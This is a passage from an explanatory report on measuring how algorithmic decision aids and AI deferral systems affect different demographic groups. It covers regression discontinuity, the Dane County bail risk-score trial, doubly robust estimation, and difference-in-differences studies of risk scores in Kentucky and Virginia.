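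This requires the reject scores, or at least the order in which they rank the cases. An auditor who has both the system's and the human's answers to every deferred case only needs to know which cases the system deferred.

The result applies only to cases at the threshold. This limitation is especially serious for deferral because a developer who wants the highest accuracy will lower the threshold as long as humans do better than the model on the next cases to be deferred. At the best threshold, humans and the model are equally accurate on borderline cases and τ_RD is close to zero, even if humans do far better on the cases with high scores. In one test by Palomba and colleagues on artificial data, accuracy was highest when the model kept 40% of cases. The effect at that threshold was 0.006, while the average effect on deferred cases was 0.347. An auditor who saw only the effect at the threshold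 might wrongly conclude that human review was useless.

### Checking the continuity assumption

The jump in accuracy equals the effect only if nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. More precisely, the average of each potential outcome has to be a continuous function of the score there. This means that the model would have been about as accurate on cases just above the threshold as it was just below, and humans would have been about as accurate just below as they were just above. Researchers can't test this directly, because the model's answers are missing above the threshold and the humans' are missing below it, so they look for signs that the assumption is false.

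A density test checks whether the number of cases jumps at the threshold. If a clinic's staff learned how the score works and re-entered some patients' details to get them a human review, there would be unusually few cases just below the threshold and unusually many just above, and the two sides would contain different kinds of patients. Cattaneo and Titiunik caution that a smooth density is neither necessary nor sufficient for the method to be valid. The standard test, from 2008, assumes that the density is very smooth on each side of the threshold. *Testing Density Discontinuity Using Spacings* (2026) proposes a test that needs weaker assumptions and uses the distances between neighbouring scores.

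Placebo tests check for effects where there should be none. An auditor can check whether patients' age or medical history jumps at the threshold, since deferral cannot change either. An auditor can also test an outcome that the treatment should not affect. In the Head Start study, for example, the researchers found no effect on deaths from causes unrelated to the programme. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) recommends testing artificial cutoffs using only cases from one side of the real cutoff, so that every case has had the same treatment. A jump in accuracy at an artificial cutoff suggests that accuracy can jump for reasons unrelated to deferral.

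Palomba and colleagues ran these checks on their own data. The galaxy-image estimates failed most of the density tests and many of the artificial-cutoff tests, because the reject scores were bunched around one value and a tiny change in score could accompany a large change in accuracy. The X-ray estimates passed the artificial-cutoff tests but failed the density test at coverages above 70%. At 80% coverage, the X-ray estimate at the threshold was 0.077 and not significant, whereas the estimate for all deferred scans, which used both answers, was 0.209.

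They also used a coin flip as a placebo outcome. This can reveal a faulty statistical procedure, but a coin flip is unrelated to everything about a patient, so the check would pass even if the patients on the two sides were completely different. Using age or medical history instead would be a more demanding test.

Some systems give only whole-number scores from 1 to 10, so no cases fall very close to the threshold. The auditor then has to assume that cases scoring 7 and 8 are comparable or guess how accuracy would change between those scores.

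### Running it separately for each group

To get group effects, an auditor can repeat the analysis within each group:

τ_RD(g) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | K = κ, G = g].

The assumptions then have to hold within each group. *Testing for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Song and Zhao, 2026) requires the density of scores to be continuous for people with each set of characteristics. A test on everyone together can miss a violation. If staff moved some men's cases above the cutoff and an equal number of women's below it, the total on each side would not change. Cattaneo and Palomba therefore recommend checking that each group's share of cases does not jump at the cutoff.

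Splitting the data also leaves fewer cases near the threshold for each estimate. Even before any split, most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates at the threshold on real data were not statistically significant, which they attribute partly to small test sets. Calonico, Cattaneo and colleagues (2025) show in *Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Regression Discontinuity Designs* that the best bandwidth is generally different for the overall effect, each group's effect and the difference between groups. In the economics papers they sampled, researchers typically used a single bandwidth for the overall and group effects and rarely calculated the uncertainty correctly.

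*Hierarchical Regression Discontinuity Design* (2023) partly solves the problem of small groups by estimating all the groups' effects in one model, which makes the estimates for groups with few cases more stable. The paper applies this method to 106 subgroups in data on a Colombian scholarship. However, such models generally pull a small group's estimate towards the others, so if that group really is an exception, an auditor may miss part of the difference.

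Groups can also have different distributions of scores. As *Covariate Adjustment in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) explains, the overall effect at the cutoff is an average of the group effects, weighted by each group's share of the cases near the cutoff. If 90% of these cases belong to group A, with an effect of 0.10, and the rest to group B, with an effect of −0.10, the overall estimate is 0.08. Group B might make up half of all deferred cases and still have little influence on this estimate.

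A comparison at the threshold can also miss a difference between groups whose scores are distributed differently. Suppose that in both groups, humans have no advantage over the model at the threshold, and their advantage rises steadily to 30 points at the highest scores. Most of group A's deferred cases score just above the threshold, and most of group B's score near the top, so the average advantage is 5 points for group A's deferred cases and 25 points for group B's. An auditor who estimates the effect at the threshold would get zero for both groups and find no difference between them.

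Palomba and colleagues suggest that if a platform's moderation teams use the same model but different thresholds, an auditor could estimate the effect of deferring to a human for scores between the lowest and highest threshold. This works only if the teams are similarly skilled and the model's accuracy varies with the score in a similar way in each team's data.

### People may react to being deferred to

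The framework assumes that a human's accuracy on one case does not depend on which other cases the system defers. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues casts doubt on this because participants' accuracy depended on the mix of images they saw. An auditor who has both the system's and the humans' answers can still measure the effect of a working system at its current threshold, because the humans' answers already reflect the mix of cases they receive. The estimate may not hold at a new threshold, because deferring more of group B's cases would change that mix and could therefore change the humans' accuracy on group A's cases.

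The X-ray study could not measure such reactions because its experts labelled the images without a deferral system. Radiologists who received only the scans that were difficult for a model might take more care over them, or tire sooner.

People may also judge a case differently when they know that a model has deferred it to them. Palomba and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people looked for animals in wildlife camera photographs. Telling them that the model had deferred an image made them more accurate on images the model would have classified correctly, but had no significant effect on images it would have got wrong. If reviewers put extra effort into cases they know the model has deferred, their accuracy could jump at the threshold, which would violate the continuity assumption.

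## How does a randomized trial measure the effect of advice on each group?

An auditor of a deferral system can sometimes compare two answers to the same case. A randomized trial of a decision aid has to compare different cases, because the same case can't be decided both with and without the aid. If chance determines which cases come with a score, the cases without one show, on average, what would have happened to the others without a score. This also holds within a group, such as women or non-white men, because chance splits the group's cases into two comparable sets.

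Imai and colleagues believe that the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was the first to test in this way how a risk score affects real judges' decisions. Several teams have since analysed its data.

### The trial

Dane County has about 540,000 residents and includes Madison, the state capital. In an interim report to the county, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe a long local debate about racial disparities. According to figures campaigners cited, Black people made up 5% to 6% of the population but 48% of the people in jail.

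People who are still in custody after an arrest have a first hearing, where a judge (formally a court commissioner) decides on what terms to release them until trial. The judge can set a signature bond, which only requires a signed promise to return, or cash bail, which requires a deposit before release. This choice does not fully determine who goes free. Some people pay the cash bail, and some with a signature bond stay in jail because, for example, immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them.

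The decision aid was the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which dozens of US jurisdictions use. Staff calculate it from the person's age, current charge and criminal record, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates. Race and sex are not inputs. The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent crime. A second tool, the Decision Making Framework, combines these with local policy and law to recommend a type of bail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

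A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only if the case number was even. Imai and colleagues treat this allocation as random because only the clerk could see the pending numbers. A prosecutor who knew the next number could have predicted whether the judge would get a printout and timed a case accordingly.

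The prosecution and the defence also had access to the printout in these cases, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the final report (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The treatment therefore includes any change in what the lawyers argued.

The county ran the trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and made other changes in the same period, such as sending more text reminders about court dates. Because these changes applied to both halves of the cases in the trial, comparing the halves didn't mix their effects with the effect of the score, as a before-and-after comparison would have.

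Much of the published research uses interim data, which cover hearings from the first 12 months and a year of follow-up for each case. Greiner and colleagues estimated that these data were roughly 20% of the information the trial would produce. Imai and colleagues kept only the first hearing for each person, which left 1,891 cases.

### Signature bonds by race and sex

The simplest outcome is whether the judge grants a signature bond. The interim counts give the effect of the advice on this outcome, in percentage points, for each of four groups.

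| | Without the score | With the score | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 64 of 81 (79.0%) | 67 of 73 (91.8%) | +12.8 | 5.6 |
| White women | 91 of 115 (79.1%) | 104 of 131 (79.4%) | +0.3 | 5.2 |
| Non-white men | 261 of 366 (71.3%) | 258 of 368 (70.1%) | −1.2 | 3.4 |
| White men | 289 of 381 (75.9%) | 276 of 376 (73.4%) | −2.4 | 3.2 |
| Everyone | 705 of 943 (74.8%) | 705 of 948 (74.4%) | −0.4 | 2.0 |

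The standard error shows how far an estimate typically strays from the true effect by chance. With p₁ and p₀ for the shares who get a signature bond with and without the score, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of cases, it is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀].

For non-white women, the effect is 2.3 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. That would usually count as statistically significant if it were the only test. But the table covers four groups, and none of the four effects is significant after a common correction for four tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

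The estimate for non-white women also depends on very few people. If the judge had required cash bail as often with the score as without it, about 15 of the 73 women would have had to post it. The judge required it of six, so the estimated effect is a difference of about nine people. Imai and colleagues did not estimate separate effects for white and non-white women because there were too few women.

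The difference in effects is 12.5 points between non-white and white women (standard error 7.6) and 1.2 points between non-white and white men (standard error 4.6), so either true difference could easily be zero.

The printout led the judge to grant more signature bonds in some cases and require more cash bail in others, and these changes almost cancelled out in the overall effect of −0.4 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues sort the same cases by what the PSA recommended, including cases in which the judge never saw the recommendation. When the PSA recommended a signature bond, the judge granted one in 85% of cases without the printout and 89% with it. When it recommended cash bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Overall, the printout raised agreement with the recommendations by 5.6 points (standard error 2.0).

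### The outcomes that a decision hides

More agreement with the score is an improvement only if it leads to better decisions. Each case falls into one of four cells, based on the decision and what the person would do if released on a signature bond.

| | Signature bond | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Would not offend on a signature bond | Correct release | Unneeded cash bail (false positive) |
| Would offend on a signature bond | Missed offence (false negative) | Correct cash bail |

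Researchers can count the cases in the left-hand column by following people with signature bonds and seeing who is arrested again. They cannot tell how many cases belong in each of the two cells on the right, because nobody knows what people with cash bail would have done on a signature bond. In this problem, known as selective labels, the decision that researchers want to judge also determines which outcomes they see.

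In the interim data, 238 of the 943 people whose judge had no score received cash bail. Any number of those 238 people, from none to all, might have been harmless, so the share of these 943 cases with unneeded cash bail is between 0% and 25%.

Studying only the people with signature bonds would not solve the problem. If the score led the judge to require cash from more of the people who looked dangerous, the offence rate among those with signature bonds would probably fall, even if cash bail was unnecessary in half of those extra cases.

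### Measuring the change without knowing the level

Ben-Michael and colleagues proved that a randomized trial can still measure how much the score changes the amount of unneeded cash bail. The proof is short. Let C be 1 if a person would commit a new crime on a signature bond and 0 otherwise. Let z be 1 for cases with the score and 0 for cases without it. As shares of all cases in each half of the trial, let

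- R(z) be correct releases, which researchers can observe
- U(z) be unneeded cash bail, which they cannot.

Everyone who would not offend gets either a signature bond or cash bail. In each half of the trial, therefore,

P(C = 0) = R(z) + U(z).

The left side is the same in both halves, apart from chance. Random allocation makes the two sets of people alike, and showing a judge a printout does not change what a person would do on a signature bond. So

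R(1) + U(1) = R(0) + U(0),

and moving the terms around gives

U(1) − U(0) = R(0) − R(1).

The right side contains only things that researchers can observe. In words, if the score leads to one more correct release per hundred cases, it must also lead to one less unneeded cash bail, because the number of harmless people is fixed. (One line of the published paper has the sign the wrong way round, but the theorem that follows it is correct.)

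The interim counts for new crimes show how this works.

| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |

Correct releases rose by 0.7 points, so unneeded cash bail fell by the same amount. Missed offences fell by 1.1 points. The total share of wrong decisions therefore fell by 1.7 points (the two changes were added before rounding), with a standard error of 3.7. The data are compatible with a considerable improvement, no change or a considerable deterioration. An evaluator who considers unneeded cash bail twice as bad as a missed offence would double the change in unneeded cash bail before adding the two.

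This calculation requires no assumption about how the judge decides, so it holds even if the judge relied on a defendant's manner in court, which no database records. But it assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a defence lawyer told a client about a high score and the client then became more careful, C would differ between the two halves.

The same steps work within each group, because allocation is random there too. These steps give the change as a share of all the group's cases. To convert that into a change in the false positive rate, an evaluator would have to divide by the share of the group who would not offend, which is unknown. In the interim data for everyone, that share is between 53% and 78%, so the 0.7-point fall in unneeded cash bail corresponds to a fall of 0.9 to 1.3 points in the false positive rate. If two groups offend at different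 rates, equal changes per hundred cases can mean unequal changes in their false positive rates.

### Results by race and sex

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a slightly updated version of the interim data, in which 25% of people were arrested for a new crime, compared with 28% in the counts above. They estimated the effect of showing the score on unneeded cash bail, missed offences and total mistakes, for everyone and separately for white people, non-white people, women and men. None of these effects was statistically significant, nor were any when they used missed court dates or new violent crimes instead of new crimes.

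Like those in the X-ray study, these tests do not compare the groups' effects with each other. They also do not separate non-white women from non-white men, so they could miss the pattern in the table of signature bonds.

The paper also estimates what would have happened if the court had followed the PSA's recommendation. The trial did not test this, and when the judge required cash bail but the PSA recommended a signature bond, nobody can observe whether the PSA was right. The researchers could therefore calculate only a range for each effect. Even so, they found that following the PSA would have led to more unneeded cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. When the outcome was new crime, this increase was statistically significant overall, for non-white people and for men. For non-white people, total mistakes would also have been significantly more common.

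Showing judges a score can affect a group very differently from having judges follow it. In Dane County, the judge's freedom to disagree probably protected some non-white defendants from needless cash bail, because the recommendations were often harsher than the judge's decisions. In the cases without a printout, the PSA recommended cash bail 195 times when the judge granted a signature bond, and recommended a signature bond 89 times when the judge imposed cash bail.

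The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to choose between the two kinds of bail. In every group, it would have required more unneeded cash bail than the judge did. Later models might do better.

### Would cash bail have prevented anything?

Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the four cells. Cash bail counts as correct for someone who would offend on a signature bond, even if that person pays, leaves jail and offends anyway. To know whether cash bail prevented an offense, one has to know what the person would do under each decision.

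Imai and colleagues sort people by both of these potential outcomes into classes that statisticians call principal strata. There are three strata when the only possible decisions are release and detention.

| | If released | If detained |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No offence | No offence |
| Preventable | Offence | No offence |
| Risky | Offence | Offence |

A useful score would make the judge more lenient towards safe people and stricter with people in the preventable group. The right effect on decisions about risky people is less clear, because detaining them has drawbacks and does not stop the offence.

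The table leaves out people who would offend only if detained. Imai and colleagues assume there are none. They point out that the assumption could be wrong for cash bail, since the strain of finding the money might push some people into crime.

Nobody can observe which stratum a person belongs to. Randomly allocating the score is not enough to estimate the effect within each stratum, because the judge does not allocate bail at random. The researchers therefore also assume that the judge's decisions are unconfounded, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, such as age, charge and criminal record, the judge's choice is unrelated to how a person would behave. People who received a signature bond can then stand in for similar people who received cash bail.

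That is a strong assumption, because the judge read a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family, and the researchers had none of this information. They checked how the results would change if unrecorded facts created a correlation of up to 0.3 between the judge's decisions and people's risk. The results were broadly similar, but those for women became very uncertain.

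The actual analysis separated small from large cash bail, which divided the preventable stratum in two. For missed court dates, it estimated that 67% of people were safe, 13% were preventable at one of the two bail levels, and 20% were risky.

### Fairness within a stratum

Imai and Jiang used these strata to define what they call principal fairness. Decisions are fair in this sense if they do not depend on a protected attribute among people in the same stratum. For example, a safe man should be as likely to get a signature bond as a safe woman. The decisions can still be fair if men receive cash bail more often overall only because a larger share of them are preventable or risky. Whether people in the same stratum are the right ones to compare is a moral question.

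For two groups A and B, the unfairness in stratum s is the gap

Δₛ(z) = |P(cash bail | A, s) − P(cash bail | B, s)|,

with both probabilities taken from cases with the score (z = 1) or without it (z = 0). The score makes decisions less fair in that stratum if Δₛ(1) is larger than Δₛ(0). Suppose a judge without a score requires cash bail from 20% of safe women and 25% of safe men. If the figures with the score are 15% and 26%, the gap has grown from 5 to 11 points.

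Imai and colleagues found hints of such a change between women and men. The judge already seemed to require cash bail more often from men than from women in the same stratum without the score, and the gap appeared to widen with it. The judge became more lenient towards women in every stratum, which suggests that the score did not help tell safe women from dangerous ones. When the strata were based on new violent crimes, the judge also became stricter with preventable and risky men but treated safe men much as before, which is closer to what the score is meant to achieve.

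The gap between white and non-white men did not change significantly. The comparison by race included only men because there were so few women.

The evidence for a wider gap between the sexes is weak. The wider gap was statistically significant only for the strata based on new violent crimes. Of the 1,891 people, 109 were arrested for such a crime, and only a few of them were women, so the results for those strata depend heavily on the statistical model.

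The raw counts show a difference in the same direction, but it is inconclusive. Without the score, 79.1% of women and 73.6% of men received signature bonds, a gap of 5.5 points. With the score, 83.8% of women and 71.8% of men received them, a gap of 12.0 points. The 6.6-point increase in the gap (calculated before rounding) has a standard error of 4.5 points, so chance could explain it. Almost all of the women's gain comes from the non-white women in the first table, and so from about nine people.

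### The final results

The final report covers all 30 months of cases, with two years of follow-up. Danser and colleagues found that the score moved decisions moderately toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 58% received signature bonds without the printout and 45% with it. Most of the difference was an increase in cash bail of $500 or less, from 19% to 30%.

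These changes had no detectable consequences. About 28% of people were arrested for a new crime when the judge had the score, and 27% when the judge did not. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two likely explanations but are not sure of either. The PSA may have done a poor job of distinguishing people by risk in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail itself may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of cases were preventable, meaning that the person would behave differently depending on the type of bail. If so, even a perfect score could have helped judges prevent few offences.

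The paper's conclusion that the score did no harm depends on which outcomes count. The judge required cash bail from more of the people with high scores, and this did not make anyone measurably safer. Having to find up to $500 was a cost to those people, though a modest one compared with more days in jail.

Neither the interim nor the final results showed a change in racial fairness. The summary of the final results reports fairness only for race, so it does not show whether the score widened the gap between women and men.

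### When one case affects another

All of these analyses assume that the printout in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. Statisticians call such an effect spillover or interference. It could easily have happened in Dane County, because the same judge decided cases with and without the score.

If the judge learned from the printouts which kinds of criminal record lead to high scores and then applied that lesson to every case, decisions would change in both halves of the trial, and comparing the halves would show no effect. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might instead ignore the score because it is missing from half of the cases. The trial would again show no effect, although the same judge might rely on the score if it came with every case.

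Imai and colleagues tested for spillover by checking whether the judge's decisions depended on how many cases had come with a score on the previous hearing day. They found no evidence of it (p = 0.71), but they warn that the test could detect only large effects. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that made the odds of a harsher decision 2.7 times as high after a day when every case had a score as after a day when none did.

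Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the test also measures the wrong thing. It compares days with more scores to days with fewer. If the judge's general attitude to the score depends on having seen it in about half of all cases over many months, that attitude will be much the same every day, and comparing days cannot reveal it.

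They model the judge's responsiveness, here the probability of following the recommendation when it conflicts with the judge's own view, as

J = b + a × e,

where e is the share of earlier cases that came with a score, b is the judge's responsiveness before seeing any, and a is how much responsiveness grows with exposure. The effect of the score on decisions is then J × ρ, where ρ is how much more often the score recommends cash bail than the judge would require it.

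If b = 0.2 and a = 0.4, J settles at 0.4 in a trial that shows the score in half of the cases, and rises to 0.6 if the court then adopts the score for every case. Suppose ρ is 10 points for group A and 20 points for group B.

| | Effect in the trial | Effect in full use |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | +4 points of cash bail | +6 points |
| Group B | +8 points | +12 points |
| Difference in effects (B − A) | +4 points | +6 points |

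The trial understates both the effect on each group and the difference between them.

The error can also go the other way. Raji and Liu consider a judge who can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings and follows fewer of them as they become more frequent. With this judge, a trial that shows half of the scores would overstate the effect of showing them all. In another version, the judge loses trust after seeing the score make mistakes. This fits medicine better than bail, because a doctor often finds out whether a warning was right, while selective labels hide many of the score's mistakes from a judge.

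To see how much this could matter, Raji and Liu divided the Dane County cases among imaginary judges who behave as the model assumes. In one comparison with two judges, either each saw the score in half of their cases, or one saw it in every case and the other in none. Changing the arrangement altered the estimated effect on bail decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but changed it little for white men.

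The simulation shows that the design of a trial can distort the results for one group far more than for another. It does not show that the real estimate for non-white women is wrong by a factor of ten, because it assumes the behaviour that causes the problem and includes only 154 non-white women. It also treats the real judge's recorded decisions as those an imaginary judge would make without advice, although the real judge had seen the score in half of those cases.

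Raji and Liu recommend allocating scores by judge as well as by case, so that some judges always see them and others rarely or never do. Such a trial would need many judges, because judges also differ in strictness. The interim Dane County data come from only one judge.

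## What can be learned when the aid was not randomized?

Courts and hospitals usually introduce a decision aid without a randomized trial. A state passes a law that gives every judge a score, or a hospital installs a tool that doctors can open when they want to. An evaluator then has only ordinary records, and must use cases decided without the aid to estimate how the aided cases would have turned out without it. To measure a difference in effects between groups, the evaluator has to do this within each group. If the comparison is sound for men but biased for women, an aid that works equally well for both will seem to work better for one of them.

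### Adjusting for recorded characteristics

Suppose a hospital's doctors choose when to open an aid and tend to open it for hard cases. These are the results for the 200 patients in group B.

| | Correct with the aid | Correct without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | +10 points |
| Easy cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | +10 points |
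| All cases | 66 of 100 (66%) | 74 of 100 (74%) | −8 points |

The aid looks harmful in the bottom row only because doctors used it mostly on hard cases. Half of the group's cases are hard and half are easy, so the adjusted group effect is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points.

Real records contain too many characteristics for a table like this, so analysts use statistical models. An outcome model predicts the chance of a correct decision for a case with characteristics X, both with the aid, m₁(X), and without it, m₀(X). A propensity model predicts the chance e(X) that such a case comes with the aid. The doubly robust estimator, also called augmented inverse probability weighting, combines them. With Z = 1 for cases with the aid and Z = 0 for the rest, it gives each case the value

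φᵢ = m₁(Xᵢ) − m₀(Xᵢ) + Zᵢ[Yᵢ − m₁(Xᵢ)] / e(Xᵢ) − (1 − Zᵢ)[Yᵢ − m₀(Xᵢ)] / [1 − e(Xᵢ)],

and the estimated group effect is the average of φᵢ over the group's cases.

The first two terms are the predicted effect. The others correct it using the outcome model's errors on real cases, with more weight on kinds of cases that rarely had the aid or rarely lacked it. In large samples, the estimate is right if either model is right, which is why it is called doubly robust.

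The hospital example shows how the correction works when the outcome model ignores case difficulty. Suppose the model predicts 66% correct decisions with the aid and 74% without it for every patient, an effect of −8 points. Doctors opened the aid in 80% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones. In the hard cases with the aid, the model predicts 52.8 correct decisions and doctors made 48, so the shortfall of 4.8 is divided by 0.8 to give −6. In the easy cases with the aid, the model predicts 13.2 and doctors made 18, so the surplus of 4.8 is divided by 0.2 to give +24. Together these add 18 correct decisions across 200 patients, which raises the estimated effect by 9 points. The same steps for the cases without the aid raise it by another 9, so the corrected effect is −8 + 9 + 9 = 10 points.

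Neither model helps if unconfoundedness fails. Suppose most of group A attends a clinic where staff routinely open the aid, and most of group B attends one where doctors open it when something a patient says worries them. If nobody records what the patient said, group B's cases with the aid are harder than they appear in the records. The aid will then seem to help group B less than it does.

Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their method for comparing judges' mistakes, which they applied to the Dane County trial, also works on observational data if unconfoundedness holds. The method also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of being decided with the aid and some chance of being decided without it. Randomizing the aid guarantees both conditions, but an analyst using observational data has to argue that they hold in each group.

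### When few members of a group got the aid

Overlap often fails for one group before another. Suppose doctors had opened the aid in only 2 of group B's 100 hard cases. Each of those two patients would represent 50 hard cases. One more correct diagnosis between them would raise the estimated accuracy on hard cases by 50 percentage points and the group effect by 25. With the same accuracy rates as in the table, the standard error of the group effect would rise from about 7 points to about 18.

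If doctors never opened the aid for group B's hard cases, the records contain no direct evidence of its effect on them. Statistical software may still produce an estimate, because the outcome model predicts the missing outcomes from other cases. When an analyst fits one model to both groups, those other cases may come mainly from group A. The aid may then appear to help both groups equally only because the analyst used a model in which its effect is the same for both.

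An analyst can guard against this by counting each group's cases with and without the aid at every level of e(X) and reporting effects only where there are enough of both. For group B, that might leave an estimate only for easy cases.

### Before and after, with a control group

When an aid arrives everywhere on one date, there may be no similar cases without it afterwards. Difference-in-differences instead compares how outcomes changed for cases the aid covers and for cases it does not cover. For group g,

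τ_DD(g) = (change for g's covered cases) − (change for g's uncovered cases).

Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the aid, average outcomes would have changed by the same amount in the cases that received it and the comparison cases. Analysts usually check whether outcomes in the two sets of cases moved together before the aid was introduced, but this cannot prove that they would have continued to do so.

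Subtracting one group's estimate from the other's gives a triple difference, which estimates the difference in effects. It can be right even when both groups' estimates are wrong. Suppose a new policy makes judges 5 points more lenient towards all covered defendants in the same month that a score is introduced. Both estimates will be 5 points too high, but the error cancels in the difference. If the policy applies only in a city where most of group B lives, group B's estimate will be too high and group A's will hardly change, so the difference will be wrong too.

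### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky gave judges a bail recommendation without changing the risk score it was based on. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, who set bail within minutes. The officer could report whether the person's risk of missing court or being rearrested was scored as low, moderate or high. The score ran from 0 to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. In June 2011, a law introduced a recommendation of release without money bail for everyone with fewer than 14 points, with no recommendation for the rest. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

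In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used defendants with 14 or more points as the control group and measured whether the judge set bail without requiring money.

| Defendants | Cases | No money bail before the law | Effect of the recommendation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 119,427 | 31.2% | +17.5 points | 2.1 |
| Black | 22,662 | 29.8% | +9.4 points | 3.7 |
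| Black minus white | 142,089 | −1.4 points | −8.0 points | 3.5 |

The recommendation appears to have helped both groups, but white defendants gained almost twice as much (p ≈ 0.02 for the difference). Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores avoided money bail about equally often. Afterwards, white defendants with these scores were 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it than Black defendants, although everyone in this range had the same recommendation.

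Albright also calculated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation. Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they more often had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points, and the remaining 6 points came from how judges used their discretion.

That gap could arise because each judge follows the recommendation less often for Black defendants, or because judges who see many Black defendants follow it less often for everyone. When Albright allowed the law's effect to vary by judge, the 8-point difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant, so most of it came from differences between judges. Black defendants were concentrated in a few counties, and judges there responded less to the recommendation. On average, judges with a 10-point higher share of Black defendants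 responded 4.1 points less. The judge plays the same role here as the old scanner in the clinic example. The loss to the group is real, but most of it doesn't come from judges treating similar defendants in the same courtroom differently.

It is unclear why these judges responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects a judge from blame if a released person commits a crime, and that judges may expect less protection in racially mixed places. Judges' experience, elections and local crime rates did not explain the pattern. But the pattern lost statistical significance once Albright accounted for whether a county was rural, so something else about larger counties might be responsible.

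### Objections to the Kentucky estimates

The law had about 110 sections, and some of its other changes could have affected bail. For example, it directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. In a revised version, Albright (2025) excludes those offences and estimates an overall effect of 15 points in the remaining cases, which number about 131,000.

The law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which had been optional. Part of the estimated effect could therefore come from judges who heard the rating for the first time. Albright examined this by comparing defendants just below and just above the 14-point threshold. After the law, those below it were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. But those above it had a worse rating and were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law,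 when the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, so the recommendation seems to account for the other 6.2. From a similar comparison between low and moderate ratings, Albright estimated that judges had already considered the rating in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% gives a range of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation's own effect near the threshold.

That range is for all defendants together. If judges in mostly white counties had ignored the rating more often before the law, the law would have changed more of their decisions by requiring them to consider it. Some of the 8-point difference would then be due to the score rather than the recommendation. The main text of the 2025 version has no analysis by race, so the estimates by race come only from the 2024 version.

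There is also little evidence on whether trends were parallel within each race. The data begin less than three months before the law, and only about a tenth of defendants had high scores. By a rough count, the control group before the law included just a few hundred Black defendants.

Defendants can also avoid money bail and still remain in jail. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, concludes that Kentucky's reform had little to no impact on incarceration rates, although the tool recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. An earlier study by Megan Stevenson, which Albright cites, also found that courts with more white defendants became more lenient after the law. After allowing for different changes in each court, Stevenson found no remaining change in racial disparities.

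### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

In 2002, Virginia began scoring people convicted of non-violent drug, fraud and larceny felonies, and recommended alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges responded to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or drop in incarceration.

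Stevenson and Doleac's difference-in-differences analysis compares people who were eligible for a score with people convicted of other felonies, over the two years before and the two years after the change. The article's 2023 appendix gives the results for about 64,600 convictions. Incarceration rose by 1.0 point (standard error 0.9), sentences became about 4% longer (standard error 2.3), and the share of people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by 0.8 points (standard error 0.5).

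The appendix also gives triple differences by race for several periods around the change. A positive number means Black defendants fared worse relative to others after the score was introduced.

| Years of data | Incarceration | Standard error | Sentence length | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.8 points | 1.9 | −3% | 6 |
| 6 | −0.2 points | 1.4 | +6% | 4 |
| 7 | −0.7 points | 1.4 | +4% | 4 |

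None of these differences is statistically significant, but a substantial difference remains possible. With six years of data, the 95% confidence interval for relative sentence length runs from about 2% shorter to 15% longer for Black defendants.

Stevenson and Doleac checked whether the mix of cases changed when the score was introduced. The share of Black defendants among eligible cases fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to other cases (standard error 1.1). This is reassuring about the share of Black defendants, but less so about whether their cases stayed similar. If prosecutors had begun to charge Black defendants differently, the share could have stayed the same while the comparison became biased for that group.

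In the 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state but, more worryingly, an increase in the courts that used the score most. Black defendants in those courts became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than otherwise equivalent white defendants, and their sentences became 17% longer, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity. However, courts chose how much to use the score, and those that used it most may have been changing in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the statewide comparison.

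### What Virginia's judges did with the scores

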